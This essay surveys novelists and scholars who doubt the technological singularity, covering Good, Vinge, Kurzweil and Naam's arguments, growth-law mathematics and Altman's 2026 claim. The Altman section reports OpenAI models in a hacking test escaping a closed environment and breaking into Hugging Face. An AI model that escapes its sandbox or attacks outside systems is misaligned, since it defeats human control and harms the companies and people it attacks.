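# Ramez Naam and Other Writers Who Doubt the Singularity

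## What the singularity is supposed to be, and who doubts it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world so fast that present models of the future fail. The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave it its present name in the 1980s, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in the 2000s. Science fiction has drawn on it heavily, but several novelists who write about such futures, including Ramez Naam and Charles Stross, have argued outside their fiction that the term is wrong, that the event is far off, or that it will not come. They are responding to three distinct predictions that share the name.

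### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines would in turn be better designers. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

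Later writers call the loop in this argument recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, which then does the same. The loop is supposed to produce the intelligence explosion. Good did not say how fast this would happen, or why the tenth improvement should come as easily as the first. If each machine in a series were more intelligent than the one before, but by half the previous margin, every premise of the argument would hold and their intelligence would still level off.

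The British scientist B. V. Bowden remarked on television in 1962 that nobody need build a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth the money. But if engineers could build one at all, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He did not derive the figure. It reflects a belief, common to most later versions of the idea, that progress has no natural reason to stop at human intelligence and that a project which reaches that level will soon pass it.

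Good thought someone would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century. He expected it to be a very large artificial neural network, good with language and taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement. That is a fair description of the systems that arrived some sixty years later. The argument does not require the machine to be sentient. Sentience is the capacity to feel or experience, which is distinct from the ability to solve problems. Good listed whether a machine could feel pain among the ethical problems and left the question open.

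### Vinge's wall across the future

*Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of essays by Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, gives a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first use of the singularity in print. Later writers argue with the talk he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In that talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Because AI enthusiasts had already been making similar promises for thirty years, he also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

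Vinge took the word from John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer. Von Neumann's colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge noticed that von Neumann appeared to mean ordinary progress, only faster. Vinge considered the superhuman mind the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches".

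Vinge saw four ways a superhuman mind might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single intelligence. The link between person and computer might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his predicted dates mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. He thought the human-computer route, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in people.

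Vinge argued by analogy that progress would speed up. Animals usually adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would outpace people in the same way, and Vinge saw no reason why it would not create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He wrote of change "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and of a post-human era a month or two, or even a day or two, after the first breakthrough. He also warned against picturing the result as a person who thinks quickly. He suggested that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years would probably not produce any human insight.

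Vinge thought novelists may have been the first to feel this. Writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, work out what technology will do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it in the near future. A writer who cannot imagine a mind cleverer than her own cannot plot a story in which such minds run the world. This is one reason so much of the argument about the singularity, on both sides, comes from fiction writers.

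Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed, so the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up, and the period would probably be seen as a golden age. The founding essay thus already contained the objection that design work gets harder as designs improve, on which Naam later built a case. In 2007 Vinge gave a talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

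### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued from trends, and his argument does not depend on a sudden awakening. He held that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to make the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. He added that success attracts more money and effort, which increases the growth rate itself, and that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and found that the computing speed a fixed sum would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He considered Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to be the fifth technology to sustain this growth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and the exponential growth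 in computing to continue.

The essay's best-known estimate is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The calculation assumes that the rate doubles every decade and counts each decade at its final rate. The first decade then yields 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate instead doubles smoothly from its 2000 level, the total is closer to 15,000. Both totals depend on a unit, the "year of progress", that nobody knows how to measure directly.

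Kurzweil could measure the price of calculation. In a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), the economist John Quiggin treated Moore's law as the key to the claim that computers will first equal and then outstrip the human mind. But cheap calculation becomes intelligence only if someone also finds the right software, and the graph of 49 machines is no evidence about whether anyone will. Kurzweil answered that researchers would find the software by reverse-engineering the brain.

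*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's claims that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human being can do, and that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. Kurzweil calls the second event the singularity. In an interview about a 2024 sequel to the 2005 book, he told the radio programme Science Friday that he still stood by the 2045 forecast, and that a machine would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's) by 2029 and probably sooner.

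Kurzweil's singularity has no moment at which machines leave people behind. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines it as "a future period" of very rapid change and predicts a world "still human" at the end of it. Kurzweil conceded in both works that the growth rates stay finite throughout. Only people who have not merged with the machines would see a rupture.

Vinge and Kurzweil disagree most about pace. In this debate, a hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, days or weeks. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades. Vinge leaned towards a hard takeoff, Kurzweil's curve describes a soft one, and Good's argument fits either.

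Uploading, or whole-brain emulation, is a route missing from Vinge's four. It means copying a particular brain's structure into a computer and running it there. This would produce a digital mind without anyone having to understand how minds work, and many people also hope it will let them survive death.

### The doubting writers

Ramez Naam is the American author of the novels *Nexus* and *Crux*, which feature neural implants, brain-to-brain communication and uploaded minds. Naam also taught at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley institution that Kurzweil helped to found, so people assumed that Naam believed in the singularity. In February 2014 Naam corrected them in two guest posts on Stross's blog. The first, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, called the hard takeoff "almost certainly wrong", because problems of this kind get harder much faster than the designer gets smarter.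 It also argued that building a sentient machine or an upload would take longer than many people projected, and that companies had little reason to try for sentience at all. Naam added to the case against a hard takeoff in the second, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. The posts drew quick replies, including *The singularity is still closer than it appears* by another novelist, William Hertling (2014). Hertling praised both posts and offered only "a slight rebuttal", comparing the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilizations, since both depend on a string of probabilities that nobody knows well.

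The British novelist Charles Stross, Naam's host, wrote *Accelerando*, which follows one family through a singularity. Readers of the book kept writing to him as if he were a fellow enthusiast, and in June 2011 he answered them with an essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*. In the passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011), Stross did not expect a hard take-off, a slow one, "or any kind of AI-mediated exponential outburst". He expected machines that attend ever more closely to human needs and have no competing sense of self. His doubts go further than Naam's, who expects enormous technical change and objects mainly to the speed and the dates. Stross admitted that he could not prove this forecast, as the excerpts in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* show.

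The American novelist Bruce Sterling, one of the founders of cyberpunk, was blunter. On the twentieth anniversary of Vinge's essay, he wrote in the online magazine Edge (2013), "It's just not happening." Vinge had listed signs that the singularity was approaching, and Sterling reported that none of them had appeared. He wrote that computer hardware was not running out of control and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. Kurzweil had just taken an engineering job at Google, and Sterling did not believe that a commercial firm would fund the end of the human era. These observations describe a single year, so later events could undermine them more easily than the other arguments here.

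The Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder came to the subject from foresight work, in which planners write several contrasting scenarios so that no single outcome catches them unprepared. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, another guest post for Stross, Schroeder (2011) contrasted such scenarios with the "default future", the one everybody assumes will happen. By that standard, a singularity with a predicted date is a poor guide even if it has a fair chance of happening. Ted Chiang, the American writer whose story became the film *Arrival*, attacked Good's argument itself in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*. Chiang saw no reason to think that being intelligent enables a mind to design a more intelligent one, and argued that real self-improvement happens in whole civilizations.

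Few of these doubts are about what is possible. Vinge named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as thinkers who argued against machine minds in principle, but the novelists do not rely on either. Naam wrote that nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy prevents machine minds, because thinking is something matter does. Stross allowed that uploading "is not obviously impossible", in a line preserved in CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity*. Sterling complained about a lack of evidence and money.

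### Three claims in one doubt

Believers had begun to divide the singularity into separate claims before Naam wrote. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter with Anna Salamon, observed that people attach several claims to the word, and argued separately for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and for a good chance that an intelligence explosion would follow it. The skeptics' case also contains three separate claims. The first is that "singularity" is the wrong word, because nothing in the forecast becomes infinite or impossible to see past. The second is that a hard takeoff is unlikely, and the third is that human-level AI is far off.

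Naam held all three in 2014, but a writer can hold any of them without the others. Kurzweil, the best-known believer, describes a soft takeoff and grants that the mathematics contains no singularity, but he puts human-level AI in 2029. Someone else might think that such a machine is a century away but will far surpass humans within a week of being switched on. The claims also depend on different evidence. If an AI matched the best human researchers at everything tomorrow, it would refute the third claim but leave the second open, since the second concerns what that AI could do next.

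## Whether "singularity" is the wrong word

Naam objected to the word in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a 2014 debate on the website io9 with George Dvorsky, a futurist who expected machine superintelligence and preferred to call its arrival an intelligence explosion. Erik Sofge had recently argued in *Popular Science* that belief in the singularity was a kind of faith inspired by science fiction, and had described Naam as a skeptic. Naam took his definition of the term from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is "a divide-by-zero moment", when a value goes from some finite number to infinity. In physics, it is a breakdown of the mathematical models at a black hole. Naam thought that smarter-than-human AI would change the world a lot, but that no graph would go to infinity, because a machine twice as smart as a person still couldn't make itself infinitely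 smart.

"No one is claiming that," Dvorsky answered. He expected machine ability to climb from nothing to a very high value in a short time, and he did not think this required a humanlike mind. He pictured a growing population of expert systems, programs that are each very good at one kind of task. Some would improve themselves or design better ones, and together they would work at speeds and scales that people could neither follow nor control. Naam replied that if nothing goes to infinity, people should stop using the word "singularity."

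Naam made two complaints about how the word "singularity" affects discussion. The first was that people use it for very different things, so nobody can be sure what an argument is about. He thought his exchange with Dvorsky already showed this. The second was that the word has acquired a "quasi-religious" aura. People who worry about their health, the climate or poverty tell themselves that the singularity will take care of it, which Naam called "sloppy and even magical reasoning". He had touched on the first complaint that February. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) quotes him as writing that the word's definition had shifted over the previous few years and its meaning had weakened.

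Dvorsky conceded most of this. He agreed that the term had lost all meaning, and complained that its baggage had made it fashionable to dismiss the whole subject. He proposed replacing it with names such as "Machine Intelligence Explosion", and Naam was delighted. The new name did not change Dvorsky's forecast, which Naam disputed on the separate grounds that self-improvement is hard.

### What it takes to reach infinity

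A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its present size. If I is machine intelligence on some scale and t is time, the rule is dI/dt = cI, where c is a constant. Starting from I₀, intelligence after time t is I₀e^(ct), and the doubling time is constant at about 0.69/c. If c is 0.1 per year, intelligence doubles roughly every seven years for as long as the rule holds. It will eventually pass any given level, but it is finite on every date.

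If the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the present level, then dI/dt = cI². This could happen if a smarter machine made larger improvements and also made them more often. The solution is I = I₀/(1 − cI₀t). With I₀ at 1 and c again at 0.1, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third fifteen months. At ten years the bottom of the fraction is zero, so the formula divides by zero, as Naam described. This is called a finite-time singularity because the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. Any power of I above one has the same effect. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date, as on Kurzweil's curve.

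Dvorsky was wrong that no one claims growth will become infinite. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) traced an argument for a real finite-time singularity to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. He also quoted a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky's version counts down through ever shorter doubling times and ends with the word "Singularity". Yudkowsky has since marked the article obsolete.

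Chalmers described a process he called a speed explosion. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so they finish their next two years of work in one calendar year, and the following round takes six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., approaches four years. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, then within four years there will be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence will exceed every finite level. Chalmers wrote that this process "would truly deserve the name" singularity.

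The scenario is dramatic mainly because the machines get faster, and much less because they get more intelligent. After ten generations, 34 hours before the end of the fourth year, they would be about a thousand times as fast as at the start but only 2.6 times as intelligent. After thirty generations, with about a tenth of a second left, they would be a billion times as fast and 17 times as intelligent. They would then have six hundredths of a second to design and build the next processor.

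Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics forbid this. He argued that speed and intelligence might still rise far beyond the human level before they reached any physical limit, and that the name would then be "not altogether inappropriate". A much more ordinary obstacle would also remove the infinity. If every generation of processors must spend a month in a factory, however fast its designers think, the total time is no longer limited to four years. Speed would end up doubling about once a month, which would be astonishing but exponential growth.

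Chalmers also distinguished three senses of the word. In the loose sense, it refers to ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He considered the core sense, which lies between these, to be Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Naam's mathematical objection is sound against the strict sense but does not apply to the other two.

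Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten tried to take the objection further in early 2018, in a series of blog posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he pointed out that a literal singularity requires the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect that, and wrote that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially.

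The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment. Human population, he wrote, once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Its doubling time therefore fell from about 70,000 years to 70, and most other measures of human output show the same pattern over the long run. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve in *Science*, fitted to world population, that reached infinity on November 13, 2026. Population growth began to slow within the decade, and the date has now passed. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever and expected technological growth to slow too, but he asked how high the rates might go first. An economy growing at 10% or 100% a year would never become infinite, but he thought most people would still call it a singularity.

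Felten's second post took up the finite case. He observed that exponential growth is common and need not feel like an explosion, since a savings account at 1% interest also grows exponentially. Even Moore's law, which by his reckoning improved computers ten-billion-fold in fifty years, had not changed the nature of human existence. He then turned to chess, where strength is measured in Elo points and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. From the 1980s on, computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, yet the best programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line. If designing machines is like chess, Felten argued, exponential growth in intelligence produces only steady gains in design skill. He modeled this by making intelligence grow at a rate proportional to its logarithm, and found that it then grows barely faster than a straight line.

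| Growth law | How long each doubling takes | Reaches infinity? |
|---|---|---|
| dI/dt = cI² | Half as long as the one before | Yes, at a definite date |
| dI/dt = cI | The same as the one before | Never |
| dI/dt = c log I | Almost twice as long as the one before | Never |

Felten admitted that nobody knows which law describes machine design, though as a student of computational complexity he found the slow one very plausible. His chess example is weak because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each extra 100 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by about 1.8, so a steady rise in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds. Whether chess programs improved steadily or explosively depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for skill at designing minds. Felten did establish that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably". Anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why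 design should escape the diminishing returns found elsewhere.

### A limit on prediction

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", not an infinite quantity. Forecasts would fail there, as he thought science-fiction writers had already found. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, a web essay, quotes Vinge's description but objects, much as Naam did, that exponential curves contain no singularities.

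Vinge's use of the word is closer to the physicist's than Naam allowed. In a black hole, the singularity is where gravity becomes so strong that the equations that describe spacetime stop making sense. Telling the Future, a newsletter on forecasting, calls it the physical equivalent of dividing by zero and suggests that Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy. But Naam's own definition included a breakdown in the models, which is what Vinge predicted.

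Dvorsky defended the term slightly differently. He understood it to mean a social "event horizon", beyond which people cannot see because they cannot grasp what greater-than-human intelligence would do. In physics, an event horizon differs from a singularity. It is the boundary around a black hole that light cannot cross from the inside, and nothing becomes infinite there. "Horizon" is therefore the better word for a limit on what people can see.

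A horizon also recedes as one approaches it. Nobody in 1900 could have described the world of 2000, yet prediction did not fail on any particular day in between. Vinge's claim is stronger because he gave a cause, the superhuman mind, that had never operated before, but it is still a claim about degree. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Sterling (2004) made several predictions about life after a singularity, although it is supposed to be unthinkable. He said the people there would not feel that they were "post" anything and would find most of their world banal. There would be many singularities, on different schedules, and people would still die.

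By Vinge's definition, no one can foresee what happens after the singularity, so no one can promise that it will bring a cure for disease or a stable climate. The people Naam complained about, who expect the singularity to solve their problems, are therefore misusing the word by Vinge's standard as well as Naam's.

### The rapture of the nerds

Some Christians believe in the Rapture, when Jesus will return and lift the faithful straight into heaven without their having to die. On his blog, The Technium, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly calls this hope "almost identical" to the hope for a technological singularity. In both, people expect a single sudden event in the near future to repair their bodies and make their minds wiser and immortal.

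People usually credit the joke to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. Stross did so in a *Guardian* interview reproduced in Canavan's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2008), where he also complained that other writers had turned Vinge's idea into "magic pixie dust that could do anything". A character in MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) aims a slightly different version, "the Rapture for nerds", at a faction called the Outwarders, according to Shalizi's review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. MacLeod was probably not the first to use the phrase. In Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of a novel that Stross and Doctorow named after the phrase, Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked it up elsewhere, but could not remember where. The phrase is less dismissive in MacLeod's novel than when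 quoted alone, since his nerds turn out to be right and do get their Rapture.

Sterling used the phrase in his 2004 talk for believers who simply wait. He thought they had talked themselves out of ordinary politics. As he saw it, they had no reason to motivate voters, raise funds or persuade the press if "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph" guaranteed the result. He called the singularity "an end-of-history notion" that was showing its age. It was nearly 2005, the earliest date Vinge had given, and the world was still intelligible. Computer networks had accelerated wildly, but water networks had not. Sterling also traced the infinity to careless definition, ten years before Naam did. He said people who leave "intelligence" undefined find it "very easy to divide by zero". He suspected that the idea flattered clever people, who liked to hear that becoming even cleverer would make them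 godlike.

Sterling looked for similar events in the past and named the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. The bomb arrived suddenly and seemed to open a new era, then became one problem among others. LSD felt world-changing but had since mostly disappeared. These comparisons are a fair warning that people can overestimate a revolution while living through it. But Good's argument rests on a machine's ability to design a better machine, and an atomic bomb cannot design a better bomb. Sterling still took the idea of a singularity seriously. He sympathized most with the people who wanted to resist one, because the industrialization of human thought worried him, and he discussed ways to slow one down, including a Nobel prize for scientists who give up dangerous research.

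Schroeder made the charge more carefully in a 2011 essay. He argued that the singularity had grown from one scenario among several into a paradigm with its own culture, champions and institutions, and so had become the default future. He compared it to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built before the Second World War and that the German army went around. He also saw in the idea a very old habit of explaining any order in the world by an agent who put it there. People once thought that God arranged the orbits of the planets. In the singularity, he wrote, people would similarly create "a semi-divine Designer" whose intelligence transforms everything.

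Schroeder wanted planners to consider other futures alongside the singularity, which he did not try to refute. He offered one called the Rewilding, in which advanced technology comes to resemble natural systems that run themselves, and intelligence does not act on nature from outside. In that future, values, which depend on the kind of body a creature has, drive change more than intelligence does. Schroeder acknowledged that all of this could be wrong, and said that settling it was not his job. His advice is sound for anyone who has to plan, however likely a singularity is, but it does not help estimate that likelihood.

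The religious comparison has the same limit. Preachers have predicted the end of the world for centuries, but their record has no bearing on whether an asteroid is heading for Earth. A forecast can resemble a religious hope and still be true, and people who badly want something to happen sometimes have good evidence that it will. The resemblance is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, particularly the dates. Kelly's best-known remark on the subject, which came up in the online discussion with Stross, is that people who predict a utopia always predict it will arrive before they die.

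The comparison also suits some versions better than others. Kurzweil's singularity promises a merger with machines, and many of its admirers hope to live forever. Good and Vinge offered no such comfort, and Vinge warned that the human race might become extinct. Chalmers restated the core argument in three premises: there will be human-level AI; AI that surpasses every human will follow soon after; and not long after that, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise applies only if nothing prevents it, whether a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop. The argument therefore promises no salvation and leaves people free to refuse. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Ted Chiang did address the reasoning, likening Good's version to Anselm's medieval proof of the existence of God.

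### Altman's announcement

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that he said this days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face. During a test of their hacking skills, the models had escaped a closed environment and reached the internet, where they looked for material that would help them complete the test.

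Journalists then had to explain what Altman had claimed, and they did not agree. ABC News described a threshold at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described AI that surpasses humans. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defined it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement. Mental Floss gave IBM's definition, growth beyond human control, and one from Dictionary.com that covers an "era or event". This disagreement strongly supports Naam's first complaint, because a machine could surpass people without improving itself, or improve itself while people kept full control of it.

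Altman had used the word in his own sense a year before, in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started, but that the singularity "happens bit by bit", as wonders become routine and people come to expect them. Researchers were using AI to do AI research faster, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved. He described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

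That description fits every point on an exponential equally well. Kevin Kenny, a reader of Felten's first post, had observed that such a curve looks the same from every point on it. A smooth curve therefore has no special moment, yet Altman told the podcast, "This is the moment." The essay also supports part of Naam's second complaint, since Altman wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, people "can theoretically have anything else".

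Other executives had used the same vocabulary for different positions. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, compared them and concluded that Altman's remark was "a claim about a word" rather than about any new ability. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk posted in July, "We are in the Singularity." Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived, and later, according to The Week, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

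The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and concluded that none had been met. People had not merged with machines, as Kurzweil predicts they will, and they could still see some way into the future. They could also switch the systems off, and a human had launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, with the usual safeguards removed. Marcus then listed ten feats that Good's machine, which surpasses any person at everything, ought to manage, and credited current AI with two at most.

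Some of these answers are better than others. OpenAI could indeed shut its models down, but by then the attack had run for several days and involved about 17,600 separate actions, by Hugging Face's count, which casts doubt on how well humans control these systems. Marcus's tally of feats dates from July, and by September an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Good's definition is still hard to meet, because it covers all intellectual activities. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, doubt that the comparison makes sense. They argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

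Several critics instead ask whether the machine has purposes of its own. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, while OpenAI's models were trying to complete a task people had given them. That is a fair reading of the attack, but it adds a requirement. Good's machine has to surpass people at every intellectual activity, but he did not require it to choose its own goals.

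The philosopher Nick Bostrom went back to the comparison with a black hole. Someone who falls into one crosses the event horizon without noticing anything, although they can no longer get out. If the singularity is like that, neither Altman nor Marcus can know whether it has happened. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning from their work. He compared using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

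Altman's statement is true in Chalmers's loose sense, since technology is changing very fast and the consequences are hard to foresee. It is false in the strict sense and always will be. In Good's sense, its truth depends on how much of the work of building AI the machines do themselves. In July 2026 people still had a large part in that work. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products but remained much weaker at choosing its own goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell did not think that even Altman believed the threshold had been met. Russell pointed out that a month before the podcast, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, a forecast that does not use the word "singularity".

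## Naam's calculation of why self-improvement slows down

Good gave no reason why later improvements should come as easily as the first. In the first of his two 2014 posts, Naam gave a few figures to show how the gains might shrink instead. Paul Baumbart, a reader, then modeled several versions of the problem in a spreadsheet, and Naam published Baumbart's graph of the results in the second post.

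### From one designer to the next

The essayist Gwern reproduces the graph's caption in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. In the caption, intelligence means "ability to do A.I. R&D", and a level 1 designer can build a level 2 machine. In Naam's example, the level 1 designer is the whole team behind the first AI, so the AI they build is twice as capable as all of them together. This is a generous starting assumption, since a machine could be smarter than any single member of the team and still be far below level 1.

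Naam assumed that the work of designing a mind grows as a power of the mind's level. He called this power, k, the difficulty exponent. A mind of level 2 takes twice as much work as a mind of level 1 if k is 1, four times as much if k is 2, and eight times as much if k is 3. Naam set k to 2 by analogy with chemistry, where the work needed by even the fastest approximate methods grows with the square of the problem's size.

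Naam gave definitions and results but no formula. The formula below is a reconstruction that reproduces his figures. Suppose that the research a designer does in one generation is proportional to its level. A designer of level 1 does 2^k units, just enough to build a mind of level 2, and a designer of level I_n does I_n times as much. The next mind takes I_(n+1)^k units to build, so I_(n+1)^k = 2^k × I_n. Taking the k-th root of both sides gives:

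I_(n+1) = 2 × I_n^(1/k)

For k = 1, the level doubles every generation (1, 2, 4, 8) and grows without limit. For k = 2, it runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches a limit of 4. For k = 3, it runs 1, 2, 2.52, 2.72 and approaches a limit of 2.83.

Measured in doublings, each generation's gain is 1/k of the one before. With k at 2, the first generation gains one doubling, the second half a doubling and the third a quarter, and the gains add up to two doublings, or a factor of four. With k at 3, the total is one and a half doublings. In general the total is k/(k − 1) doublings, which is finite for every k above 1. Each generation here takes the same time, unlike in Chalmers's speed explosion, where the time per generation shrank like this and the gains in intelligence held steady.

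Naam thought that difficulty might well grow faster than any power of the intelligence level. He considered it quite likely that boosting intelligence is the same type of problem as the traveling salesman problem, where finding the exact shortest route through a list of cities takes exponentially more work as the list grows. If building a mind of level I takes e^I units of work, the same reasoning gives I_(n+1) = 2 + ln I_n. The levels run 1, 2, 2.69, 2.99 and settle near 3.15.

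The exponential ceiling is higher than the one for k = 3 because the exponential grows more slowly at first. Between levels 1 and 2 it rises by a factor of only 2.7, compared with 8 for the cube. An exponential eventually overtakes every power, but the machines level off before that happens. Naam described the exponential line as the lowest on Baumbart's graph, so either the graph had no cubic line or the spreadsheet used a slightly different rule.

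### The figure Naam corrected

The first post originally gave a different result, which Naam described as "not escape velocity." In the version on Stross's blog, which Gwern quotes, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, so self-improvement would go backwards.

Naam left out his example's starting point, in which a human team of level 1 built an AI of level 2. If the work required grows with the square of the level of the mind being built, an AI of level 2 that does two units of work can build a mind of level √2, or 1.41, which is 71% of its own level. But by the same rule, the human team could only have built a machine of level 1. Restoring the missing factor of 2 turns 1.41 into 2.83, which is 41% above the first AI. The 71% figure was impossible in any case because, as Gwern observed, a program can copy itself and so produce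 a successor that is 100% as intelligent.

In the corrected numbers in the updated post on Naam's own site, the AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, that successor designs one 19% more intelligent, and the series tops out "at an overall doubling". The doubling is from the first AI's level of 2 to the ceiling of 4, so the last machines are four times as capable as the human team. Naam still concluded that this was "Not a takeoff." But the correction weakens his argument, because shrinking gains would make Good wrong about the runaway but right for several steps, while he would be wrong from the first step if machines could only build stupider machines.

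### One number and one clock

Naam's definition provides the scale that Felten's argument from chess lacked, since a mind of level 2 does twice as much AI research as a mind of level 1. But research ability depends on insight, speed and the number of minds at work, so two copies of a level 1 machine might together do the work of a level 2 machine without anyone designing anything new.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that recent models often avoid this problem by measuring computational efficiency, but they then describe growth in the supply of AI labor, not in intelligence. Ord also shows that a choice of scale can create an infinity. If a machine stops making mistakes, its rating becomes infinite when engineers use the average time between mistakes, but only reaches 100 when they use the percentage of correct answers.

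A single number can also hide bottlenecks. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of a programmer who spends 5% of the working day searching through code. A perfect search tool would make this programmer only about 5% faster. If AI research consists of many different tasks, a machine must get better at nearly all of them before its level rises much. This supports Naam's argument because it makes each new level harder to reach.

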